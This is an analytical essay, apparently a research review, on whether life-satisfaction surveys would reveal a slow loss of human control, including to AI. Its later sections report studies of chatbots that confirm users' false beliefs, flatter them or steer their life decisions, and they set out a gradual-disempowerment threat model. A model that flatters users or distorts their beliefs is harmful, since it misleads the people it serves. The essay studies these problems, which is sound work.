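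The result depends heavily on the memory error. Prati and Senik assume that, on average, people misremember how they felt five years ago by no more than how they felt two weeks ago. They found support for this in an experiment on remembered income, but it tested recall over only one and two years, and people may remember pay better than feelings. If the true error were 0.6 points, the highest value they tried, the scale would have moved up by only about 1.3 points in half a century.

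They also applied the method to three crises in which scores had held up surprisingly well:

| Country | Reported scores | Scores after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Higher in 2020 than in the years before | Lower in 2020 |
| France | Among the highest on record in 2020 | Lower in 2020 |
| Ukraine | The same in 2023 as in 2018 | Down by about 2 points |

The pandemic is relevant to lost agency because lockdowns took away many everyday freedoms. Steady scores could mean that people coped well, but Prati and Senik cite research that found serious anxiety and depression rose by about 25% worldwide. That makes it more likely that the scores missed a real fall in well-being, although it doesn't show how much of the fall came from losing freedom.

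The two-point drop in Ukraine is less certain than it looks. The correction assumes that people misremember the past in the same direction in good times and bad, but the same researchers found in 2022 that unhappy people exaggerate how much their lives have worsened. Ukrainians may therefore have remembered 2018 as better than it was. The 2018 and 2023 surveys also questioned different people, and millions had left the country in between.

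Prati and Senik also found that in German data from the 1980s, events such as marriage and job loss explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the change in corrected scores as in ordinary ones. This suggests that the correction captures real changes in satisfaction. But the correction relies on how satisfied people remember being, and a man who has just found work may assume he was unhappier without it.

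### Different people's scales

Two people can also use the scale differently at the same moment. Researchers try to correct for this with vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people whose lives everyone rates. If Danes rate the same fictional life higher than Italians do, they probably rate their own lives more generously too. When Viola Angelini and colleagues used vignettes to adjust life satisfaction scores in ten European countries, Denmark fell from first place to fifth.

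Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues similarly use calibration questions to adjust for differences in how groups use the scale. Either method could also help detect recalibration over time. If a panel study included the same vignettes every year, a gradual rise in their ratings would suggest that people had become more generous raters. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, though, because people may judge a stranger's life by a different standard than they apply to their own.

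### Are the steps the same size?

Even someone whose scale never changes might use it unevenly, so that going from 8 to 9 means a bigger improvement than going from 3 to 4. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* with 1,127 people in Britain and the United States. After answering a life satisfaction question, people moved a slider for each number to show how far apart they felt the numbers were.

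The researchers scored the spacing from 0, for perfectly even steps, to 1, for a single step that covers the whole range. Their preferred estimate of the average was 0.17, so most people's steps were somewhat uneven. The sliders started in random positions, which would have scored about 0.3 if nobody had moved them.

If the steps on a well-being scale are uneven, the average score can rise while average well-being falls. Suppose a policy lifts one person from 4 to 7 and drops another from 9 to 7, so the average score rises by half a point. If each step above 7 is worth twice as much as each step below it, the second person has lost the equivalent of four points, and the average has fallen by half a point.

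Kaiser and Lepinteur tested whether uneven spacing between points on the answer scale could reverse about 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. They could reverse about 25% of results by assuming a plausible amount of unevenness, and about 60% by allowing any amount. These results aren't necessarily wrong, since the researchers searched for a spacing that would reverse each one. Of the results originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% stayed significant at the 5% level whatever the spacing.

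Comparisons of size were much less reliable. For example, the income needed to make up for being unemployed varied substantially with the spacing. This complicates the use of the WELLBY, which gives every one-point change the same monetary value.

However, the Happier Lives Institute, which studies cost-effective ways to improve well-being, cites a 2020 review in which Michael Plant tentatively concluded that researchers can treat the steps on these scales as equal in size and the scores as comparable between people.

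Uneven steps on the rating scale matter less than recalibration when interpreting one person's steady score. If the steps on the shop worker's scale are uneven but stay fixed, two answers of 7 given two years apart still mean she feels about the same.

### Can people be wrong about how they feel?

In a 2007 article, the philosopher Daniel Haybron argued that people can be badly mistaken about their own affect, even while they are feeling it. This challenges our assumption so far that people know how they feel and only have trouble turning it into a number. A sharp pain is hard to miss, but people can easily overlook a vague mood such as mild anxiety, especially if it is always there. A man who has been tense for years may realise it only a few days into a holiday, when the tension lifts.

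If Haybron is right, some people who seem to have adapted have just stopped noticing that they feel bad. The shop worker might sincerely say she feels fine while sleeping badly and snapping at her children. The man on holiday would probably say that he had been tense all along and that the tension had spoiled a good deal. His answer counts against the objection that a feeling nobody notices isn't a feeling at all, or doesn't make a life worse.

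Researchers can't easily tell how common such mistakes are, because they usually find out how people feel by asking them. Haybron's argument makes large errors plausible but doesn't show that they are typical. It also applies more to questions about mood than to questions about life satisfaction, since someone's judgement of her life can be sincere even if she has overlooked her anxiety.

The main defence of well-being scores is that they predict what people do. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people who were less satisfied with their jobs were more likely to quit, and that the relationship was close to linear. Cahit Guven, Claudia Senik and Holger Stichnoth found that couples were more likely to divorce when one partner was much less happy than the other. George Ward found that governing parties in European elections won more votes when national life satisfaction was higher.

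These findings are strong evidence that the answers contain information about how people feel, but much weaker evidence that people use the scale the same way over the years. If all employees' scores rose together while their satisfaction stayed the same, the least satisfied would still be the most likely to quit, and the scores would predict quitting as well as before.

### How much adaptation could be recalibration?

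Recalibration probably accounts for a minority of the apparent adaptation to illness and other personal losses, perhaps a tenth to a third. This is a rough judgement based on the small effects in the patient studies. Prati and Senik also note that Odermatt and Stutzer checked their results against Germans' memories of their past satisfaction, and concluded that recalibration couldn't fully explain how satisfaction changed after major life events. For whole countries over several decades, the share could be from very little to more than half.

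Recalibration doesn't explain why scores stay low after some losses. If unemployed men lower their standards, their reported drop of about a point understates how much worse they feel.

Recalibration can also hide gains. Steven Stillman and colleagues studied Tongans who had entered a lottery for visas to New Zealand. Those who won and moved had higher incomes, but they placed themselves no higher on a ladder from poor to rich than those who had lost. But when asked where they had stood in Tonga, the migrants put their old lives 0.75 steps lower. This suggests that people in growing economies may feel better off but grade their lives more harshly, which would be another explanation for the Easterlin paradox.

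Both kinds of recalibration could happen at once. If a country grew richer while its people lost control over their lives, they could come to judge their lives by higher material standards and expect less of a say. Their satisfaction scores would then understate both the gain and the loss, and the average could stay level even if people felt better or worse overall than before.

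## Would a slow loss shared by everyone show up less than a sudden one?

A slow loss would lower scores in any one year's survey less than a sudden one would, although people might feel it just as much over time. If a whole population suffered the loss together, researchers would also struggle to explain the drop, because they would have no unaffected group for comparison.

### What studies of dated events leave out

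Most research on adaptation concerns events that have a date and happen to some people but not others. Researchers studying widows, for example, know which interviews came before the husband's death and which came after. A slow loss of control has no such date. If a clerk's software takes over one more decision every few months, an interview from five years ago already reflects some of the loss and can't serve as a clean baseline.

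A comparison group wouldn't help either. If every employee in a country loses control at about the same pace, the comparison group loses it too, and the two groups' scores won't differ however bad everyone feels. Many statistical models also include a separate term for each calendar year, which absorbs anything that made everyone more or less satisfied that year. The term keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of a recession for an effect of widowhood, but it would also absorb a general loss of control.

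Studies of widowhood or disability can suggest how fast people adapt, but not what happens to a population that keeps losing a little. Frederick and Loewenstein's equations at least give a prediction for that case, if people adapt to small losses in the same way as to large ones.

### Ten at once or one at a time

Suppose people lose 10 units of control, either all at once or 1 unit per period for ten periods. Each period, their adaptation level moves halfway toward their actual level of control (*a* = 0.5), and the felt loss equals the gap between the two.

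| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt loss, 10 at once | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Felt loss, 1 per period | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In the slow case, each new loss adds to what remains of the earlier ones, but the felt loss never goes above 2. With a gap of 2, people's standards drop by 1 each period, which is as fast as their control is shrinking. If *d* is the loss per period and *D* is the whole loss, then:

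$$\text{ceiling on a slow felt loss} = \frac{d}{a} \qquad \text{total felt loss} = \frac{D}{a}$$

The total is 20 in both cases. Spreading the loss out lowers the peak from 10 to 2 but leaves the total unchanged.

A slow loss is therefore easy to miss for anyone looking for a sharp drop, but it isn't always harder to detect than a sudden one. A survey in period 10 would show almost no effect from the sudden loss, because people would have adapted by then, while the effect of the slow loss would be at its largest.

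The totals match only if doubling the gap doubles the felt loss. The next table adds two curved responses, both of which give a felt loss of 10 for a gap of 10.

| How the felt loss grows with the gap | Peak, sudden | Peak, slow | Total, sudden | Total, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 |
| Faster (gap² ÷ 10) | 10 | 0.4 | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| More slowly (√(10 × gap)) | 10 | 4.5 | 34.1 | 53.0 |

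If harm grows faster than the gap, a slow loss does much less total harm than a sudden one and is very hard to detect. If harm grows more slowly than the gap, a slow loss does more total harm. People may also fail to notice small gaps. If they felt nothing until the gap reached 2, they would feel the sudden loss for three periods and would never feel the slow one.

A lasting component, *c*, matters most in the long run. Suppose each unit of lost control also adds a discomfort of 0.1 that never fades. Once all 10 units are gone, people feel permanently worse by 1, whether the loss was fast or slow. The slow loss causes slightly less discomfort along the way, because people keep some control for longer, but surveys taken decades apart would show the same drop.

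### Testing Machiavelli's advice

In *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli advised rulers to inflict injuries all at once and hand out benefits little by little. That is good advice if doubling a gap less than doubles the hurt, as in the bottom row of the table.

Frijters, Krekel and Ulker (2020), in *Machiavelli versus Concave Utility Functions*, tested it on Australians whom a panel study interviewed every year from 2002 to 2017. People reported whether any of twelve bad and six good events had happened to them in the past year, and in which quarter. The researchers estimated how each event affects life satisfaction from two years beforehand to more than two years afterwards. They then added up the effects of all the bad events in a person's life at each interview to form an index, *N*, which is zero or negative. In the 2022 revision, *Should Bads Be Inflicted All at Once, Like Machiavelli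 Said?*, the estimated effect on life satisfaction is:

$$0.816N - 0.201N^2$$

Satisfaction falls by 1.02 points at an index of −1 and by 2.44 points at −2, more than twice as much. The harm starts to grow disproportionately after about two bad events in a year, or after only one if the outcome is mental health. Five bad events in the same year were as bad as eleven in separate years.

This contradicts Machiavelli and suggests that a slow loss would do less harm in total than a sudden one. But the difference is modest. By the same equation, ten separate shocks of −0.1 would do 0.84 points of harm in total, 18% less than a single shock of −1. Frijters and colleagues calculate that spreading each person's own bad events evenly over the years would reduce the harm by only about 2.5%, partly because most people's troubles are already spread out.

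The events were also very different from a slow loss of control. They were bereavements, serious illnesses and injuries, separation, redundancy, a major worsening of finances, crime and jail. Each happens at a particular time and affects only some people, and almost anyone would notice it.

Five of these events in one year are also five separate troubles rather than one loss that happens in five stages. They may hurt more together because each uses up time, money or friends' patience that a person needs to cope with the others. Software that takes over one more decision doesn't usually use up those resources. The study is therefore good evidence against Machiavelli on personal disasters, but weak evidence about gradual losses.

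### How long a drift takes to show

Suppose life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points and a survey questions 1,000 new people each year. By the usual 5% standard, two years' averages must differ by at least this much before chance is an unlikely explanation:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{1000} + \frac{2^2}{1000}} \approx 0.18$$

A sudden drop of half a point would be clear in the next year's survey. If a loss of control instead lowered the average by 0.02 points a year, two surveys would have to be about nine years apart for the expected drop to be large enough to be statistically significant. Even then, researchers would have only an even chance of a significant result, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured drop as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance, the surveys would have to be about twelve and a half years apart.

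Researchers could detect the drift sooner if answers varied less or samples were larger. The Australian answers had a standard deviation of only about 1.4, and with that spread, detection would take six years instead of nine. With 100,000 respondents a year, researchers could detect a difference of 0.018 points, which is less than one year's drift.

A larger sample can't remove the other influences on the average, though. Turkey's ladder score fell by 1.2 points in four years, fifteen times as fast as the drift in this example. Over nine years, most countries have a recession or a change of government, and their populations age, so nobody could tell whether a loss of control had caused a drop of 0.18 points.

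### Does company make a loss easier to bear?

People might also mind a loss less if everyone around them has suffered it. The best-known evidence is *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003), which used seven years of British panel data. Unemployed people, especially men, had better well-being when more people in their region were out of work, or when their partner or someone else in the household was. Clark's explanation is that unemployment breaches social norms less where it is common. In an earlier version, Clark (2001) also found that other people's unemployment often lowered the well-being of those who had jobs.

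*Boon or bane?* found a similar pattern in the German panel but explains it differently. For both employed and unemployed men, the effect of regional unemployment depended on how secure their job prospects were. High regional unemployment strongly lowered the well-being of men with good prospects, but it did less harm to men with poor ones, and some of them were even better off. The study found no clear relationship among women.

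Hajdu and Hajdu (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?* They analysed answers from 130,264 people in 137 European regions and compared each region with itself over time. When a region's unemployment rate was 10 percentage points higher, employed people were 0.3 points less satisfied with their lives, and the gap between them and the unemployed was 0.26 points wider.

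The gap widened noticeably only when Hajdu and Hajdu allowed for the possibility that unemployment may hurt more in some regions for unrelated reasons, such as stingier benefits. The adjustment makes sense because, without it, the effect of benefits can look like the effect of high unemployment. For happiness, the gap didn't clearly widen with or without the adjustment.

*Well-being and unemployment during the Great Recession* (2020) followed 15,798 people in Britain from 1998 to 2014. Once the recession came, the social norm to work no longer made any difference to well-being in areas of high unemployment. When many others are also unemployed, people may feel less ashamed of being out of work, but in a slump they also face more competition for every job. Hajdu and Hajdu accept the point about shame because studies that measured the norm directly mostly found that unemployed people were less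 unhappy where it was weaker.

Widespread hardship can show up clearly in survey averages. If ten people in every hundred went from work to unemployment, their own dissatisfaction would lower a region's average by about 0.1 points. The 0.3-point drop among people who still have jobs matters more, though some of it may come from other troubles in a bad economy.

If everyone lost control together, people would probably feel less shame and envy. If only one employee needs permission for every decision, she may think her manager distrusts her. She may mind less if the whole firm needs permission, but she still can't decide anything herself.

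### Gains that cancel the drift

A steady improvement in something else could completely hide a slow loss. A lasting income rise of about 30% seems to add roughly 0.3 points to one person's life satisfaction. If that held for a whole country, economic growth of 2% a year would add about 0.02 points a year, enough to cancel the drift in the example.

Economic growth probably hides a shared loss of control less than this suggests, since a raise seems to do less for people when everyone gets one. Losses also tend to affect people more than gains. Frijters and colleagues cite British and German panel data in which a fall in income changed life satisfaction more than an equal rise did. They also cite a similar finding for national booms and recessions. Nobody has shown that a loss of control outweighs a gain in income in the same way, but if it does, it would take a larger gain to hide the loss.

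Falling unemployment may hide more of a slow loss. In Hajdu and Hajdu's estimates, a fall of 7 percentage points, about the size of Hungary's in the 2010s, goes with a rise of 0.2 points among people in work, which would offset ten years of drift.

Falling unemployment can't mask the loss indefinitely, because it can't keep falling. If people kept losing control and kept minding it, average reported well-being would start to drop once unemployment stopped falling. But by then an economic slowdown would look like the obvious cause.

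### Forgetting what was normal

A country's average can also recover without anyone adapting, because people who remember the loss die and people who never had the control grow up. Suppose everyone who remembers having more control stays half a point less satisfied for life, while those who never had it don't miss it. If half of adults never had it after thirty years, the average drop will be a quarter of a point. A survey that questions different people each time would show a slow recovery, but a panel study that follows the older people would show none.

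Standards can shift in much less time than a generation. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied what Americans wrote about the weather in 2.18 billion Twitter posts between 2014 and 2016. They counted each county's weekly weather posts and compared its temperatures with those of the same week in the 1980s.

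People commented more on the weather when a cold week was unusually cold for the place and season, but after about five years of such weeks, they no longer did. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially in the most recent of those years. Comments on unusual heat in humid places faded even sooner, though that estimate is less precise.

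The researchers then checked whether people had stopped minding the weather by measuring how positive or negative the wording was in posts that didn't mention it. The wording was still more negative during extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of exposure. People apparently no longer found the weather worth mentioning, though it still worsened their mood.

When people's baseline moves this quickly, even severe warming may never seem very unusual to them. Moore and colleagues found that in a high-emissions projection for this century, temperatures would usually be only slightly above what people had come to expect, and would be below it in 26% of years.

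If people's standards for control lagged about four years behind their circumstances, *a* would be roughly 0.25 per year. A loss of 1 unit a year would then feel like 3.8 units by the tenth year instead of 2, so a survey would be more likely to detect it. But the weather study suggests that expectations and feelings can adapt at different speeds. If that is also true of control, questions about mood might detect a loss that people no longer think to complain about.

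The comparison is limited because Twitter users aren't typical of the population, and counting positive and negative words is a crude way to measure mood. Moore and colleagues think people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and other acute events. Most importantly, a humid heatwave is physically uncomfortable whether or not anyone thinks it unusual, while someone who doesn't notice losing control may feel no discomfort.

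## What have satisfaction measures shown about AI and human control so far?

People tend to approve of conversations in which they hand their judgement over to a chatbot, and most studies of AI and well-being have found only small effects. Neither is much evidence for or against humanity losing control to AI systems. Approval of a conversation, satisfaction with one's life and people's collective control over their institutions can each change without the others. For example, a woman might love a chatbot's advice to leave her husband and regret the divorce two years later, while her say over her government stays the same.

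### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want. One reason is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the systems' dependence on people, though less visible, matters more. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out.

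AI could end this dependence. A firm that lets software choose its suppliers may undercut a rival that waits for a manager's approval, so even firms that would rather keep people in charge face pressure not to. States face the same pressure from other states. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and depends less on its people.

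Policies that protect people's incomes from AI can weaken their political influence. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the German cash trial, monthly payments increased people's reported life satisfaction and autonomy. A national scheme might do the same while giving the government power over everyone who relied on the payments.

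Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks, and crime may fall and public services may improve. In the absolute form, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Well-being scores would almost certainly fall in the absolute form, but they could rise in the relative one. If, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people could no longer reverse their loss of influence by the time they went hungry, the fall in scores would come too late to help them prevent it.

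Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human control will be hard to measure, partly because there is often no outside standard for how well a whole economy or culture serves people. They propose measuring who does the work and who makes the decisions, and none of their measures is a survey of happiness or life satisfaction.

### Do institutions serve people now?

The argument assumes that present institutions serve human preferences fairly well, which many people would dispute. Kulveit and colleagues cite Leggett, who argues that corporations already pursue profit at the expense of human welfare, and that the law can even oblige them to do so where regulation is weak. If most people have little influence today, they have little influence to lose, and a steady satisfaction score might mean that nothing has changed.

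Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection. They claim only that some mechanisms keep institutions partly in line with what people want and that AI could weaken those mechanisms, not that institutions are just or satisfy everyone. The objection doesn't refute this narrower claim, since a government that serves people badly can still come to serve them worse.

It is less clear that needing people's labour makes institutions responsive. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them no say. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and a responsive government, though it was a democracy long before it found oil. Labour seems to give people power mainly when they can withhold it, and legal rights can probably replace some of that power if their labour is no longer needed. Nobody knows how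 much, because no state has yet managed without its people's work.

Rentier states also offer a rough test of the surveys. The great majority of people in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates say they are satisfied with their freedom, although they can't vote out their rulers. If AI made other states equally independent of their citizens, people there might report being just as satisfied. But most residents of the Emirates are migrants who chose to move there, and some people may be afraid to complain. Citizens of a democracy would also remember having the power they lost.

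### One and a half million conversations

Individual conversations are easier to study than whole states. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the papers aren't independent.

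Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. They looked for conversations that could push someone in one of these directions. The table gives approximate rates from a summary Anthropic published.

| Potential distortion | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
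| Reality | Claude confirms a man's theory that his colleagues are spying on him | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | Claude tells a woman that her partner is toxic and she must leave | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | Claude writes a break-up message, which the user sends word for word | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Even so, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest share of any topic, and less than 1% of those about software development. Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely objected.

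These rates are rough. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement.

The rates also describe potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They regard both figures as minimums because someone who regrets a message Claude wrote for them may never return to say so.

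### What users thought of them

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion.

Conversations scored well below average when they showed signs that users' values or actions had actually been distorted. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then written things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases ended relationships because of them, still rated their conversations above average.

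The low ratings after regretted actions partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases. They relied largely on users' own expressions of regret, and someone who has just complained about a message is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Users who followed Claude's advice and were glad of it might not have been counted at all, so the result doesn't show that people who act on a chatbot's advice usually regret it. It still suggests that people's approval before they know the consequences can be a poor guide to what they will think later, although the study didn't follow the same people from one rating to the next.

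The users with false beliefs are a bigger problem for satisfaction measures because, like the shop worker whose scheduling software ignores her preferences, they didn't know anything was wrong. A man who believes Claude has exposed a plot against him will be grateful for the answers that misled him, so asking him how satisfied he is can't reveal the harm.

People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from other users. Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings probably over-report very good and very bad experiences. The pattern held across topics, so it can't be explained just by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer.

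Ratings also matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and let the preference model pick among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. Training on such preferences may therefore not make the problem much worse, but it doesn't seem to fix it.

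### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Experiments can show how people react to different answers, because the researchers decide which chatbot each person gets. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three chatbots without telling them how the chatbots differed. One chatbot agreed with the participants, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice.

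In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Afterward, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. This explanation closely resembles Helson's adaptation level, but applies to conversations instead of weights.

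The difference was small, and the researchers had classed this outcome as exploratory in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, it would suggest that people can like a chatbot that makes the rest of their social life less satisfying, and that a question specifically about that part of life can detect the change.

More flattery doesn't always make people more satisfied. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one designed to be objective and two designed to flatter. People were most satisfied with the ordinary one, which averaged 4.41 out of 5, and least satisfied with the objective one, at 3.76.

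### Workers in exposed jobs

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) is the best-known study of AI and workers' satisfaction. It used the long-running German panel to compare people in occupations that AI was likely to affect with people in other occupations between 2000 and 2020. Workers were classified by their first occupation in the survey, so that later job changes caused by AI wouldn't distort the comparison. The two groups' well-being had followed similar paths before AI became widely available.

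The researchers found no sizeable negative effect on well-being or mental health. If anything, the exposed workers' health improved, perhaps because their jobs had become less physically demanding.

The result depends on how the researchers analyzed the data. Their 2023 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*, used the same panel and years but reported that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs since 2015. A small negative effect is therefore still possible, though a large one is unlikely.

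The data also end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. German workers in exposed jobs were mostly dealing with much weaker systems than today's, and some may not have used AI at all. The study didn't measure whether they had lost any say over their work. A translator who can ignore the phrases her software suggests and a warehouse worker whose software sets his route might both count as exposed, but only the warehouse worker has clearly lost control.

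### People who talk to chatbots

Trials of chatbot use are more recent, although at least two used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

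Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, who had presumably received suggestions about their hobbies, 60% said the same. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

These participants' well-being ended up no different from the control group's. If the nine groups in the trial were about the same size, a simple comparison would often miss a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations. That is about 0.4 points on a typical 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale, more than a lasting 30% rise in income seems to add. The trial can therefore rule out only fairly large effects.

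The null result matters for the question of control mainly because the chatbot influenced what many people did about their careers and relationships. A well-being survey a few weeks later would not have detected that influence. Following advice isn't the same as losing agency, since people follow doctors' advice without giving up control of their lives. But if the chatbot's advice had been subtly bad for its users, or had served someone else's interests, their well-being scores might have looked the same for some time.

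Longer studies give a slightly more negative picture of heavy use. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time using it were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but people decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer use. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

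Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up intensive use had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. Users whose initial use was one standard deviation more intensive ended up only about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being by this route. The researchers measured later use, social contact and later well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot.

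Some AI tools may improve well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, found that students with an AI mental health tool became slightly less lonely over a semester than those without it, and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging.

Together, these studies suggest that ordinary chatbot use changes average well-being very little over a few weeks or months, and that heavy use for companionship may do some harm. They can't show what happens after ten years, or when a person's bank, employer and doctor all also rely on such systems.

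### How much control do people feel they have over AI?

Answers to direct questions about control are less reassuring than answers to questions about well-being. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that more than half of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and that more than half said they would like more control.

People with no such control can still be satisfied with their lives, so these answers are consistent with the studies of well-being. The answers also show that many people notice a lack of control and mind it, at least when asked. This is evidence against the idea that no survey would detect the loss because nobody would be aware of it.

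The questions still measure only how much control people feel they have over AI in their own lives. Someone who switches off the AI features on her phone may feel in control even though an insurer uses AI to set her premium. Later polls will also be hard to interpret, because if fewer people say they want more control in 2030, people may have gained some, or they may have stopped expecting it, as many British hospitality workers stopped thinking they should have a say in decisions about their jobs.

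### What a null result at one level shows about the others

People can collectively lose control to AI even when each conversation with it is faultless. Suppose every official in a ministry asks an AI system for advice, gets accurate and balanced answers, and acts on them in line with her own values. Nobody is disempowered by the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, but if the ministry can no longer work out a policy without the system, voters and ministers have lost some of their ability to choose a different policy. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind of harm they measured.

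They also deliberately leave out lost skills, unless people need those skills to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered by their definition. This is reasonable for judging one person's situation, but it also means that conversations about software, about 40% of the total, count as almost harmless, even though Kulveit and colleagues expect people to become unnecessary in this kind of work. Low rates of distortion are therefore reassuring about how Claude treats its users, but they are almost no evidence of how much the economy still needs those users.

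Null results for life satisfaction are a little more informative. The German study makes it unlikely that AI had badly hurt the average exposed worker by 2020, and the trials make it unlikely that a short conversation does lasting damage to the average user. But studies of averages can easily miss rare harm. If dependence on chatbots lowered life satisfaction by a full point for one adult in a hundred, the national average would fall by 0.01 points, far too little to detect by comparing two ordinary surveys.

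Satisfaction measures have shown much less about collective control, because both kinds of study compare people who live under the same institutions. If AI made the German government less responsive, a translator and a bricklayer would lose the same influence over it, so comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the loss.

Unhappiness also doesn't show that voters have lost control over AI. A country could keep firm democratic control over AI while some of its citizens became lonely or deluded through talking to chatbots, and evidence that voters still had power would not comfort those citizens.

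## What would reveal a loss that satisfaction scores miss?

A better measure is worth looking for only if people can lose something that matters without feeling worse. Whether that is possible depends on what makes a life go well.

### What people feel and what they would choose

Economists can judge whether an outcome is good for someone by its experience utility, which is how good it feels while she lives with it, or by its decision utility, which is how strongly she would choose it over the alternatives. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) argue in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* that governments shouldn't rely on either alone.

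Choices can be plainly mistaken. In one experiment, people chose between two operations for colon cancer, each of which cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first operation, the other 20% died, while with the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as a colostomy. Most people chose the first, even though more than 90% said they would rather live with any one of the complications than die, which made the second operation better by their own standards.

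Relying on feelings leads to a different mistake. If paralysed people regained their old mood, a government that cared only about mood would see little reason to prevent spinal injuries. Yet patients in a good mood may still want their health back. In one of Loewenstein and Ubel's studies, the typical colostomy patient would have given up 18 of her last 120 months to live without the colostomy.

The researchers tested whether people make such trades only because they don't realise how well they adapt. They asked people to recall past events and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. After this exercise, people gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But the exercise did not significantly change how many years of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. People seem to want the use of their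 legs for reasons other than mood, although a stronger lesson about adaptation might have changed their answers.

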